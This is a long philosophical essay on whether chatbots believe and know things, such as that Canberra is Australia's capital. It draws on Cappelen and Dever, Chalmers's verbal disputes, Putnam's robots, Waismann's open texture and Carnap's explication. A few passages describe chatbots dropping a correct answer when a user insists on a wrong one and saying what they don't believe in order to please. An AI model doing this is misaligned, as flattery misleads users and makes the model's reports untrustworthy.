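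One worry about the method is that it works on everything, but it doesn't always improve our predictions. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. But we could already predict that, so the beliefs add nothing. Similarly, we predict an apple's fall less accurately from a wish to reach the ground than from the law of gravity.

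Crediting a chatbot with beliefs does help us predict what it will say. If we assume that it believes Canberra is the capital of Australia and aims to answer helpfully, we can predict that it will say "Canberra" when asked in Spanish, solve a crossword clue about Australia's capital, and send a tourist who wants to see the national parliament to Canberra rather than Sydney. Nobody could make these predictions by following the network's arithmetic. The tourist example also fits Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it, and one's other beliefs, were true. Sending the tourist to Canberra achieves the chatbot's aim of being helpful only if the parliament is there.

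The Asterisk essay describes an experiment that shows how much a single belief can predict. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's answers changed across many differently worded questions, and it began recommending the tower to visitors to Italy, but it still located the rest of Paris correctly. The sentence "It believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" accurately sums up these results.

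Davidson raised an objection in *Rational Animals*. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better explanation of one's behaviour than that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes it is flying towards one. Davidson thought the observer might be justified in saying so but would be wrong. An interpretationist can answer that an engineer can predict the missile's behaviour just as well from a simple explanation of how it responds to heat, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing, as with the lectern. No engineer has such a simple explanation for a chatbot's behaviour. It is slightly uncomfortable, though, that the chatbot would no longer count as having beliefs if someone found one.

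L. A. Paul, whose taxonomy of knowers runs from worms to language models, objects instead that we can't tell apart systems that behave alike by interpreting them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a vast table of every possible exchange. Interpretationism seems to imply that if the machine would say just what a thoughtful person would say, it has that person's beliefs, which most people find absurd. Millière and Buckner explain that language models don't work this way, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and have a limited capacity for memorising. So the example doesn't show that chatbots lack beliefs, but it does suggest that what goes on inside a system matters to whether it has them, contrary to interpretationism.

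The complaint is even stronger for knowledge than for belief. Gettier's Smith, whose belief about the ten coins is true by luck, behaves just as he would if he knew. So does the agent that got "Canberra" from a hoax page. Behaviour at the time can't reveal the difference, which lies in how the belief came about. Even if interpretationism is right about belief, it must be combined with a theory of justification before anyone can conclude that the chatbot knows.

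### A name nobody had used before

The main alternative to crediting chatbots with beliefs is to treat them as libraries. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and others hold that language models are a "cultural technology", a means of passing on what people have written, and that they have no more beliefs than a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this view and then challenge it.

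The defence also addresses the new sentences that chatbots write. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. A program could replace the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" to produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, but it still means something because the name and the sentence structure both come from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model's new sentences can get their meaning from human writing in much the same way.

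New *names* are harder to explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give facts about them under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him that before, so the reference can't come from the training text.

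A defender of the library view could look for a human being somewhere else who supplies the meaning. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training. But models without that training can probably do the task too.
- The developers. A thermometer can report a temperature nobody has ever thought of, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But if two teams built the same model for different purposes, it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful text.
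- The user who wrote the request. But the name would seem just as meaningful if a random process had happened to produce the same request.
- The reader. They find this the most promising, but a reader can also make sense of marks that the wind has left in sand, and those marks mean nothing.

They argue that it is simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This description also predicts how the model will answer further questions about her. An interpretationist would count that as direct evidence that the model has intentions and beliefs, so anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being right should become somewhat more confident that models have them. They add that this conclusion is more modest than it sounds, because rabbits and spiders have beliefs too.

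The Robespierre example is weaker than it looks. One clue was a famous pamphlet advocating the rights of the third estate, which fits the Abbé Sieyès better, but Sieyès, unlike Robespierre, wasn't executed. In Shanahan's game of twenty questions, a chatbot that had supposedly thought of an object had not settled on one. GPT-4 may similarly have been adding plausible clues about the Revolution without settling on a person. One could test this by asking it many times, from the same point in the conversation, who Marion Starlight was. Lederman and Mahowald's second example avoids the problem. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names, so it is clear what the names refer to. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this but hadn't established how reliably models could.

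Millière and Buckner report an explanation from Jessica Pepp that assumes less. On her account, new names need only a primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind, which may not require beliefs or intentions. If she is right, a model can be more than a library and still not believe anything. Even on Lederman and Mahowald's account, a further argument is needed to get from believing to knowing.

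### From "it answered my question" to "it knows"

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take that step at the start. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that ChatGPT has beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions, as people do. They begin with something that anyone can observe, namely that if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that the capital is Paris. Then they add a set of links, of which these matter most here:

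- if something can be relied on to answer many different questions about a subject correctly, it has knowledge of that subject;
- anything that knows something also believes it.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT has knowledge, and infer from this that it has beliefs. The traditional analysis instead builds knowledge out of belief, which lets a sceptic stop the argument at once by denying that chatbots believe anything. Cappelen and Dever also insist that each step in their argument rests on evidence, not on a definition. Finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is strong evidence that he is the murderer, even though he might be innocent. Similarly, someone might answer correctly without knowing, but correct answers are how we normally find out what people know. Accepting this evidence for students but rejecting it for chatbots without a reason is special pleading.

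They expect resistance to the opening observation, particularly the reply that "ChatGPT told me" is loose talk. Their best evidence against this reply is how speakers respond when challenged. A man who says his fridge is angry with him will back down if a friend asks whether fridges get angry, and explain that he only meant the ice machine is broken. But if he says ChatGPT told him how to get from Heathrow to central London, and the friend asks whether ChatGPT really tells people things, he will stand by it and describe the directions. Loose talk also allows adjustment, as when we say dinner will be ready in *roughly* an hour, and they find nothing similar in talk about chatbots.

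This does seem to show that people mean what they say, but not that they mean anything about a mind. A tourist who says that a sign told her the museum closes at five won't back down either, since the sign does say so, but nobody infers that the sign knows when the museum closes. "Tell" has a literal use for things that merely carry information, and "answer" may have one too. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a sign doesn't respond to a variety of questions. But a pocket calculator answers a huge variety of sums correctly, and few people would say that it knows arithmetic. If the reason is that the calculator doesn't understand the questions, then the argument depends on our being able to observe that ChatGPT understands the questions it is asked, which is close to what the sceptic denies.

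### Do the observations assume the answer?

Cappelen and Dever take this charge seriously. They grant that evidence can be sound and still be too close to the point at issue to persuade a particular audience. For example, someone who doubts that there is a monster in Loch Ness won't be persuaded by the claim that people have seen it, though one could start from the fact that people have reported seeing it. But they reply that no starting point would satisfy every sceptic, and that nearly everyone without a prior theory shares theirs. They also think it is a mistake to start with a theory of understanding and then check whether chatbots fit it. Biologists found frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog, and we find out whether someone speaks Mandarin by having a Mandarin speaker talk to them.

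Looking at examples is good advice when people agree on what the examples are, as they do about which animals in a pond are frogs. People dispute whether chatbots know things, so we need to do more than look at them, just as a biologist would if she suspected that one of the frogs was a robot.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that people are extremely good at detecting minds, with a success rate well above 99%. We hardly ever think that a fridge has a mind or that a neighbour lacks one, and even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled people only briefly. The figure is believable, but it comes from easy cases. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a conversation was human, so detecting a mind was nearly the same task as detecting a person. Success at that task may not carry over to harder cases such as language models. Cappelen and Dever partly concede this in a footnote,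 where they accept that someone who detects one feature by means of another will be unreliable when only one of the two is present. They reply that we also credit fictional creatures with minds when their bodies are nothing like ours.

A sceptic should check whether the answers come from the person asking, as they did with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do sums. This became clear when he failed with questioners who didn't know the answer. Chatbots pass this test every day, because users mostly ask about things they don't already know. So seeing a chatbot answer correctly is fair evidence that it has the information, but weaker evidence that it understands or believes it.

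### What is its evidence for Ulaanbaatar?

Knowledge also requires justification, and a critic may say that a chatbot can't have any because it has no senses and therefore no evidence. Cappelen and Dever point out that ChatGPT can usually give reasons. When they asked whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it mentioned the band's abrasive sound, its do-it-yourself ethos and the punk bands it inspired. If you tell ChatGPT the colour of your car and then ask what colour your car is, its evidence is what you told it.

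But what is the model's evidence that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia? Cappelen and Dever reject the answer that its training text told it so, even though this answer would suit them. The network didn't understand English at the start of training, so it couldn't learn anything by being told. Models' outputs also contradict many claims in their training text.

They suggest instead that the model's inclination to continue a text in a certain way is itself evidence for the model, much as a feeling for grammar is evidence for a speaker. English speakers can sense whether a string of words is grammatical, often without being able to explain why, and we treat that feeling as evidence because long exposure to English produced it. Perhaps a model's inclination to write "Ulaanbaatar" is likewise a way of *seeing* what the capital of Mongolia is, with a faculty that we don't have. They put this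 tentatively and allow that the inclination may be evidence only in an extended sense.

The comparison is ingenious, but what English speakers accept largely determines what is grammatical in English, whereas what people write doesn't determine which city is a capital. A feeling for grammar trained on English speech can therefore hardly go far wrong. But many people have written that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a model that had merely absorbed what people tend to say would sometimes be inclined to agree. The model's inclination is good evidence only if training has made it follow the truth where popular opinion is wrong.

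An externalist doesn't need the comparison, since on that view a reliable process is enough for knowledge, whether or not the chatbot treats anything as evidence. This is the better reply to the critic, though it won't satisfy an internalist.

### When the wording changes the answer

All of these arguments depend on "believes" describing something fairly stable. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think this is the weakest point in the case for belief. They argue that models represent the world according to all the leading theories of representation they consider, and the Othello-playing model is one of their main examples. But a belief also has to combine with desires to guide action. If a small change in the wording of a question changes what a model says, it is hard to explain its answers by a single set of beliefs and goals.

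They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation involves a separate agent. The agent that plays chess with you on Tuesday wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote for you on Monday. This explains differences between conversations, but not why a chatbot says "Canberra" and then accepts "Sydney" three messages later. It would also make "ChatGPT knows the capital" a claim about many short-lived agents that mostly agree.

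The second reply is that the model does have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. A chatbot that gives way over Sydney might be like a waiter who agrees with a customer that a terrible wine is excellent. This may be right, and it fits the finding by Sturgeon and colleagues that models playing historical characters changed what they said much more than their internal record of what is true. But Cappelen and Dever suggest that ChatGPT believes things because it is inclined to say them, and that account fails if models often say what they don't believe. Their answers would also be weaker evidence of what they know.

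Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open and call for more research on how stable the answers are. They think the question will be easier to settle for those who take beliefs to be internal states with a certain role, because researchers can examine everything inside a model. Cappelen and Dever are less confident. A researcher may find a part of a network that responds most strongly to pictures of a dog's snout and label it a snout detector, but something other than that label has to make the network represent snouts. That is fair, but if a chatbot's words and behaviour conflict, looking inside it may be the only way to find out which to trust. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) calls the existence of such stable states "largely an empirical matter", quoting earlier work by Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann.

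*Deflating Deflationism* examines the general form of the argument from unreliable answers. A failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure better. The paper compares the model to a pupil who does well in arithmetic until a different teacher sets the test, and then does no better than chance. The natural conclusion is that the pupil never understood arithmetic and perhaps memorised the first teacher's questions. Other failures have better explanations. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", for instance, because they receive text in chunks of several letters rather than letter by letter, which is more like poor eyesight than ignorance of counting. Similarly, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that it was Noah. Showing that a chatbot doesn't know the capital of Australia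 therefore requires a pattern of failures on questions about capitals that has no better explanation.

### "It only predicts text"

The same paper addresses the objection that we don't need to attribute beliefs to a model, because its training to predict text already explains everything it says. This argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one about prediction is better. Often they don't compete. A neuroscientist can explain why a woman reached for her coffee, and it can still be true that she wanted some. Likewise, a network may predict "Canberra" in the right places by storing the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

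Saying that the chatbot "was trained to predict text" also does little to explain a particular answer, since it would apply equally well if the chatbot had said "Sydney". Saying that it knows the capital implies that it will get related questions right, and that claim could turn out to be wrong. According to the paper, the complaint does succeed in some cases. When a model writes that it is in pain, the many descriptions of pain in its training text explain this well enough, and supposing that it is in pain adds nothing to the explanation. This matches the difference between knowledge and pain found in Wittgenstein's remarks.

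*Deflating Deflationism* ends by recommending "modest inflationism". On this view, people's widespread habit of attributing undemanding mental states to chatbots is some evidence that chatbots have them. The paper counts knowledge, belief and desire as undemanding, and consciousness as demanding. Belief, for example, might be just an internal state that represents something as true and plays the right part in producing behaviour.

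The paper claims only that this account of belief is plausible, and that a model which fits it has a real mental state of a lean kind, even if human belief involves more. A speaker may then say that the chatbot believes Canberra is the capital, so long as it is clear that "believes" has this lean meaning. One could add truth and a reliable process to get a lean version of the traditional analysis of knowledge. But this position gives up part of the fourth answer, which was that the *ordinary* word applies to chatbots as it stands. Malcolm's observer at the window could say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak without first explaining which sense of "thinks" he meant.

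## The view that the question is about how to use a word

If a speaker has to explain what she means by "believes" before saying that a chatbot believes something, her explanation may already include everything she has to say about the chatbot. People who give the fifth answer to the Canberra question think the same is true of "knows". In their view, once we have described how often the chatbot is right, what it does with the information and how it arrives at its answers, there is no further fact to discover, and we only have to decide whether to call the result knowledge.

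### Turing's question and Dijkstra's submarine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asks "Can machines think?" but declines to answer by looking at what the words normally mean. He writes that if common usage settled the matter, we would have to look for the answer in a Gallup poll, which he calls absurd. He asks instead whether a machine could do well in a game where an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to work out which is which.

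Later in the paper, Turing calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In the next sentence, which people quote less often, he predicts that usage and "general educated opinion" will have shifted enough by the year 2000 for people to talk about thinking machines without meeting any objection. It would be odd to expect educated opinion to change on a question with no content. Turing probably meant that "think" was too unclear in 1950 for the question to have a settled answer, and that living with such machines would change this.

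The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet and also "know that it had written it". In reply, Turing imagines an oral examination in which the examiner asks the machine why its sonnet has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. Examiners use such questions to find out whether a candidate has learned something "parrot fashion". Turing therefore replaces "Does it know?" with a question we can test, which is whether the machine's answers hold up when someone questions it further.

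In *The Annotation Game*, Harnad (2008) objects that Turing changes the subject, because his game tests what a machine can do, whereas thinking is an internal state. This is a fair complaint about the game, but someone who thinks that only a choice of words remains once the machine has been described can include its internal workings in that description. Researchers can examine those workings directly in a language model.

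Turing's forecast has only partly come true for "know". When Fierro and colleagues asked philosophers in 2024 whether language models know things, more than half said no. Anyone who tells philosophers that a chatbot knows the capital of Australia should therefore still expect some of them to disagree.

The best-known comparison is from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said in a 1984 talk, *The threats to computing science*, that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He was calling the question idle rather than senseless, since a submarine's designer doesn't need to answer it. But he thought the words did harm, and he blamed Turing's question, along with John von Neumann's comparisons between computers and brains, for confusing a young science about its own subject. In another talk, *On the cruelty of really teaching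 computing science*, he complained that people plan for new things in "yesterday's vocabulary", which doesn't quite fit.

The linguist Noam Chomsky uses the same comparison to suggest that there is nothing to find out, whereas Dijkstra thought that nobody needs the answer. In an interview transcript published by The Singju Post, Chomsky says of language models, "You want to call that swimming? Okay". He seems right about submarines. Russian has one verb for what swimmers and ships do in water, but Russian speakers don't learn anything more about submarines from that.

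However, submarines are an easy case because nobody disputes how they move. Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine* points out that whether they swim depends on the definition of swimming, which people usually take to involve moving parts of the body. To apply that definition, we have to know that a submarine has a propeller and no flippers. Chomsky describes language models just as briefly, saying that they find statistical regularities in huge amounts of data to guess the next word. Someone who thinks that training has also given the network something like a map of the world will find this description incomplete, and that disagreement isn't about how to use a word. The question can be only about the word "know" if both sides accept the same description of the model.

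### Putnam's robots

In *Robots* (1964), the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a careful early case for treating the matter as a decision. He imagines a robot called Oscar, who obeys the same psychological laws as human beings but is made of different materials. Putnam puts mental words about Oscar in what he calls "raised-eyebrow" quotation marks. Oscar "knows" that it is raining when he is in a state that plays the same role in his behaviour as knowing does in ours. Putnam says that whether we can remove the quotation marks is "what we have to decide".

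Most of the paper is about whether Oscar is conscious, and Putnam rejects every argument he considers on either side. He answers the claim that a robot only plays back behaviour, as a gramophone plays music, by pointing out that a robot that learns could make a joke its programmer had never thought of. He also rejects the claim that consciousness is simply what matter has when it is organised in a certain way, because its defenders haven't shown that the word means this. He concludes that nobody has identified a rule of English that we would break by calling Oscar conscious, or by refusing to.

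He also explains why each answer seems obvious to some people. The philosopher Paul Ziff had argued that we judge whether something is alive by its structure, so that if a flower turned out to be full of gears, we would call it a clever mechanism and not an unusual plant. Putnam replies that this works for flowers because they don't do much. When something acts like an animal, we give more weight to its behavior. Oscar behaves like a person but has the insides of a machine, so our usual ways of judging give conflicting answers.

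Putnam thinks there is no undetected fact about Oscar that would settle the question. He supposes that the robots build robots of their own, and that a robot philosopher with a complete physical and psychological description of these new robots wonders whether they are conscious. Putnam thinks it is clear to us that the philosopher isn't missing anything, and that we are in the same position with Oscar. He concludes that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery", and that until we decide, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false, although we understand it. Putnam would extend the word "conscious" to robots, because he thinks discriminating between hard and soft bodies is as silly as discriminating between skin colours.

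The story of the robot philosopher will persuade only readers who already think such a description leaves nothing out. Anyone who thinks consciousness is a further fact will say the philosopher is missing it too. The argument works better for knowledge, which is more like an ability than an experience.

Putnam's argument doesn't apply directly to chatbots, because he stipulates that Oscar is psychologically like us. Chatbots differ from us in ways that anyone can observe, such as giving up a correct answer because a user insists on a wrong one. These differences could be good reasons for deciding one way or the other.

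"Decision" may also be the wrong word, because usage often changes without anyone deciding to change it. People came to call machines "computers", for example, without making a collective decision to do so. *Mere Robots and Others*, a comment printed after Putnam's paper, complains that he is "too ready to give robots the vote" but admits that we might "helplessly" accept a robot as one of us if we actually met one that talked all day.

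### A cat that comes back to life

Many ordinary words have cases like Putnam's robots, which our use of the word doesn't settle. In 1945 the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what we should say about a creature that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. We could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and our use of "cat" doesn't settle which. Waismann called this *open texture*. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) reports that his German term meant the porosity of concepts, and that William Kneale suggested the English one. Margalit explains in *Open Texture* that words have it because we can't imagine every possible situation in advance, so no set of rules can settle how a word applies in all of them. Open texture is different from vagueness, since a vague word like "heap" is unclear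 even for ordinary piles of sand, while "cat" becomes unclear only in strange cases like Waismann's.

Until recently, people may not have needed to decide which abilities the word "know" depended on. Anyone who could answer questions about hundreds of capitals in full sentences could usually also remember the conversation the next day, explain where they had learned the answers and take the blame for mistakes. Chatbots have some of these abilities without the others.

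Waismann's account differs from the view that "the chatbot knows" is senseless. Someone who says that the number two is blue has misused a colour word, but people can call the giant creature a cat, or refuse to, without misusing "cat". Followers of Wittgenstein who think the sentence about the chatbot is senseless need existing usage to exclude chatbots. On Waismann's account, existing usage may leave the case open, in which case people can extend the word "knows" to chatbots without making a mistake.

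In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami (2025) traces Waismann's idea back to Wittgenstein and criticizes Waismann for not properly separating points about meaning from points about what we can find out. If we can't tell whether an animal is a cat because it is hiding under the bed, a better look would settle the question. Much of our uncertainty about chatbots is of this kind, and more research could remove it. There is a gap in the meaning of "know" only if we have the relevant facts about a language model and still can't say whether it knows something.

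The gap, if there is one, also has limits. A chatbot that confidently answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital doesn't know that it is Canberra, however we decide to use the word "know". Cappelen and Dever would deny that there is a gap, since people already say that chatbots know things and stand by that claim when challenged.

### Barring the word

We can test whether a dispute is only about a word by forbidding the word and checking whether people still disagree. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls this the *method of elimination*. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but he never gets behind it. Once everyone has stated these facts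 without the words "go round", they have nothing left to disagree about.

Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. He tests for this by barring the word and looking for a sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute, so that settling it would at least partly settle the dispute. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was verbal. He allows one exception, for words so basic that the dispute can't be stated without them.

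Suppose Nora says a chatbot knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and Felix says it doesn't. They agree to stop using "know" and similar terms such as "is aware", and to write down what they think is true of the chatbot.

They first check the chatbot's accuracy. Felix suspects that it often answers "Sydney", so they ask the question in a hundred new conversations and get "Canberra" every time. If Felix now concedes, they were disagreeing about a matter of fact.

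But Felix may expect the answer to change with the wording. They can test this too, by asking in Spanish, hiding the question in a crossword clue or insisting that the capital is Sydney. Suppose the chatbot sticks to "Canberra" in 90 of 100 such tests. Nora calls that stable and Felix doesn't. More testing won't help, because they agree on the number and are now arguing about the word "stable". Chalmers recommends barring the word "stable" too. Nora may then turn out to be thinking of a tourist who wants to visit the parliament, and Felix of a pupil who argues with the chatbot. They can agree that the chatbot is dependable enough for the tourist but not for the pupil.

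The next question is what the chatbot does with the information. It is easy to check whether it tells someone who needs a visa for Australia's neighbours that most of the embassies are in Canberra. It is harder to find out whether all its answers about Canberra depend on a single stored fact or on a separate habit for each kind of question. Nora and Felix could agree about every answer it gives and still disagree about this, and someone would have to look inside the network to settle it.

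It is a matter of fact whether the chatbot can give reasons for its answer and whether those reasons influenced it, but Felix and Nora cannot simply observe whether the reasons are good enough. Felix, an internalist, wants evidence that the chatbot itself can consider, whereas Nora is satisfied with a process that reliably produces true answers. For disputes like this, Chalmers suggests giving each side its own term, such as "justified₁" for Felix's standard and "justified₂" for Nora's. Some people on the two sides will then agree that the answer is justified₂ but not justified₁, and have nothing left to dispute. Others will still have a real disagreement, but it is about whether people *ought* to take the word of a source that meets only Nora's standard.

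Accountability also has a factual part. Nora and Felix can check whether the chatbot corrects its earlier mistakes and whether its owner has to pay when it misleads a customer, as Air Canada had to. But testing the chatbot can't by itself settle whether we should begin to hold chatbots themselves to what they say, because that is a question about what to do.

So the disagreement may be about the facts, what people should do, the word, or some mixture of these. Chalmers stresses that what a dispute is about depends on who is arguing as well as on the sentence they are arguing about. Calling the Canberra question "just semantics" is therefore a claim about particular people, and it may be true of Nora and Felix but not of two other people.

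Felix might add to his list that the chatbot has no experiences. Chalmers thinks "conscious" is one of the basic words that we can't replace. Two people may agree about everything else about a mouse and still have a real disagreement about whether it is conscious. If Nora thinks the chatbot has experiences, she and Felix have a real disagreement too. But if she agrees that it has none, and they differ only over whether something without experiences can know a fact, their dispute is again about the word "know", and we can bar that word again.

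### "But does it really know?"

Felix may say that he accepts every item on Nora's list but still thinks the chatbot doesn't *really* know. Chalmers replies that it is hard to see what could depend on this. If Felix means that most people wouldn't call it knowledge, he should do a survey, which is a sensible way to find out about words, though not about machines. If he means something else, he should explain it to Nora. Chalmers thinks that someone who understands all the other facts, and still puts great value on learning whether they amount to "really" knowing, has made a fetish of the word.

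Kornblith, who thinks knowledge is a natural kind, would disagree. He says he is investigating knowledge itself and not our concept of it, so for him chatbots could turn out to lack it, as kelp turned out not to be a plant. Chalmers thinks Kornblith would have a stronger case if he dropped the claim about what knowledge really is and said only that reliably produced true belief explains certain things, such as why plovers manage to protect their chicks. That seems right, and the kelp example fits it. After biologists discovered how kelp is related to other living things, they stopped calling it a plant because a category based on ancestry explains more than one based on looking leafy. They could have kept calling it a plant, but the discovery gave them a good reason to prefer the new usage.

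More worryingly, "know" may itself be one of the basic words. Chalmers mentions that some philosophers think so, and Williamson's view that knowledge is too basic to break down into parts suggests the same. If they are right, Nora and Felix could run out of other words and still really disagree. Each substitute on their lists seems to need "know" to explain it. They used "evidence", but Williamson holds that a person's evidence is just what that person knows. They would also want to exclude lucky answers, like that of the agent that relied on a hoax page, but philosophers still don't agree on which kind of luck rules out knowledge.

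This shows that "know" is hard to define, but so are most words, and that isn't enough to make it basic in Chalmers's sense. His test doesn't require a definition. Nora and Felix only need to be able to state whatever they still disagree about without using "know". They can fully describe the hoax page, how it assigned cities to countries and how the agent used it without saying whether the agent knew anything. If they agree on all of that, and on how far they ought to trust the agent next time, it is hard to believe that they still disagree about anything except a word. The word "ought" looks much harder to replace. Chalmers lists some uses of "ought" about belief among his candidates for basic concepts, and much of what seems irreplaceable about "know" may come from those uses.

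### Is a choice of words pointless?

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, describes the standard reaction to a merely verbal dispute as declaring it over, because its topic was a pseudo-problem. That is the right reaction to the squirrel dispute. But the choice of words can still matter, as Chalmers acknowledges despite his enthusiasm for exposing verbal disputes. Whether an act counts as "murder" or "torture" may depend partly on how we use the word, yet people's lives can depend on the answer.

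The meaning of "know" can matter in the same way. Suppose the seller of a house promises to disclose every defect known to her or her agents. The surveyor's report mentions a crack in the foundations, but only her AI agent has read it. Even if everyone agrees about what the agent did with the report, the buyer will still want a court to decide whether the defect was known. The court can't dismiss this as only a question about words, because what the seller promised to disclose depends on what "known" means.

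In Putnam's account, a general decision lets us investigate particular cases, so we don't decide separately what to say about each robot and each mental state. Once the robots in his story accept the machines they have built as members of their community, they can find out whether one of these machines is conscious just as they would with a fellow robot. Similarly, if we decide to use "know" for chatbots, we will still have to find out whether a particular chatbot knows the capital of Kazakhstan by asking it, probably several times in different ways.

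Some choices are also better than others. If we stretched "know" to cover anything that gives correct information, thermometers and road signs would know things, and we would need a new word for what pupils have and thermometers lack. If we restricted it to creatures with human parents, we would have to say that the thirsty visitor from another planet doesn't know where the well is, even as it leads its companion there. Astronomers who argued about whether Pluto is a planet already agreed about its size and orbit. Chalmers thinks they were arguing about what "planet" *ought* to mean, given what scientists and everyone else use the word for, and he considers that a substantive question.

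Chalmers expects that most philosophical terms have several useful concepts near them, each suited to a different purpose, and that it matters little which one gets the old name. Nora and Felix could keep "know" for people who can answer for what they say and use another term for a chatbot that reliably names capital cities correctly, if someone can define the new term precisely enough for it to be useful.

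## Proposals for a new definition of knowledge for machines

Nora and Felix need someone to define their new term. Philosophers call this kind of work *conceptual engineering*, which means assessing a concept and changing or replacing it where it works badly. People who give the sixth answer to the Canberra question think "know" works badly for machines, because we learned to use it for people and it brings expectations that may not fit a chatbot. They propose a concept with stated conditions, so that we can check whether a chatbot meets them without first agreeing on what the everyday word covers.

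### From warmth to temperature

The standard account of such replacements comes from Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher of science, who called them *explications*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of the task from 1950, "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". He made four demands on the new concept, each of which it has to meet to a sufficient degree:

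- similarity: people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one;
- exactness: it has explicit rules of use;
- fruitfulness: it helps us to formulate many general statements, such as scientific laws;
- simplicity: its rules, and the laws in which it appears, are simple.

Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, goes through one of Carnap's own examples, in which "temperature" replaces "warmer", in the sense of how warm things feel. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature. Thermometers give the new concept exact rules, and it appears in the law relating a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume. Simplicity matters least because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, it only decides between candidates that already meet the other demands.

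The new concept can differ from the old one in some cases. On a winter morning, a metal handrail feels much colder than a wooden one beside it, though a thermometer shows the same temperature for both, and nobody concludes that the thermometer is wrong. Similarly, a new concept of knowledge could have a few odd-sounding implications and still be a good one. Carnap's readers usually think fruitfulness mattered most to him, so we should judge a new concept mainly by what it would help us find out about machines.

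The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication does nothing for someone with a philosophical problem about an everyday concept. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. He thought that the concepts people use depend on their purposes, and that a concept built for science can't replace the ones we use in kitchens and law courts. If someone wonders whether a thing that feels warm to one person and cold to another is really warm, a thermometer reading doesn't settle the question, and offering one, he wrote, is "to change the subject".

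Pinder thinks this objection is subtler than its critics suppose. Strawson was concerned with people whose own reasoning has led them to a conclusion they can't accept. For example, a vivid dream might be indistinguishable from waking experience, so it seems that I can't know I'm not dreaming, and therefore can't know that I'm sitting in my armchair. To help someone with this problem, we have to show her which step is wrong and why it looked right. A new concept of knowledge on which she does know she is in her armchair would do neither. Someone might be similarly torn over whether chatbots know things, because they answer like someone who knows and yet there seems to be nobody there. Telling her that a chatbot meets the conditions for a newly defined term won't make her less puzzled.

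This is a good objection to using a new concept to answer the old question, but not to using it for something else, such as comparing one model with another. Pinder distinguishes full explication, in which theorists give up the old concept for their theoretical work, from partial explication, in which they introduce a new one and keep both. Partial explication seems to be enough for machines, since a researcher can use the new concept in the laboratory and still use the old one in everyday conversation.

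### A thermostat with three beliefs

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made an early attempt of this kind for belief. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". In his account, a thermostat can have exactly three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right.

He started so low for a practical reason. In 1983 he explained that if we begin by defining a mind and include most human qualities in the definition, we will conclude that no present machine has one, and we won't be able to use what we already understand about beliefs and wants. He preferred to take mental words one at a time and ask when each is useful. In his view, we may credit a machine with a belief if doing so tells us the same thing as it would tell us about a human being. It is worth doing if it helps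 us to work out what the machine will do next, or how to mend it or make it better.

If the heating is running in a room that is already hot, either the thermostat "believes" that the room is cold because its sensor is faulty, or it "believes" that the room is hot but can't turn the boiler off because the wiring is faulty. A repairer who thinks this way will look in the right place. She could say the same thing without "believes", since a thermostat has few enough parts to describe directly. McCarthy writes in his abstract that, for some machines, mental words are "sometimes necessary to express what is known" about their state.

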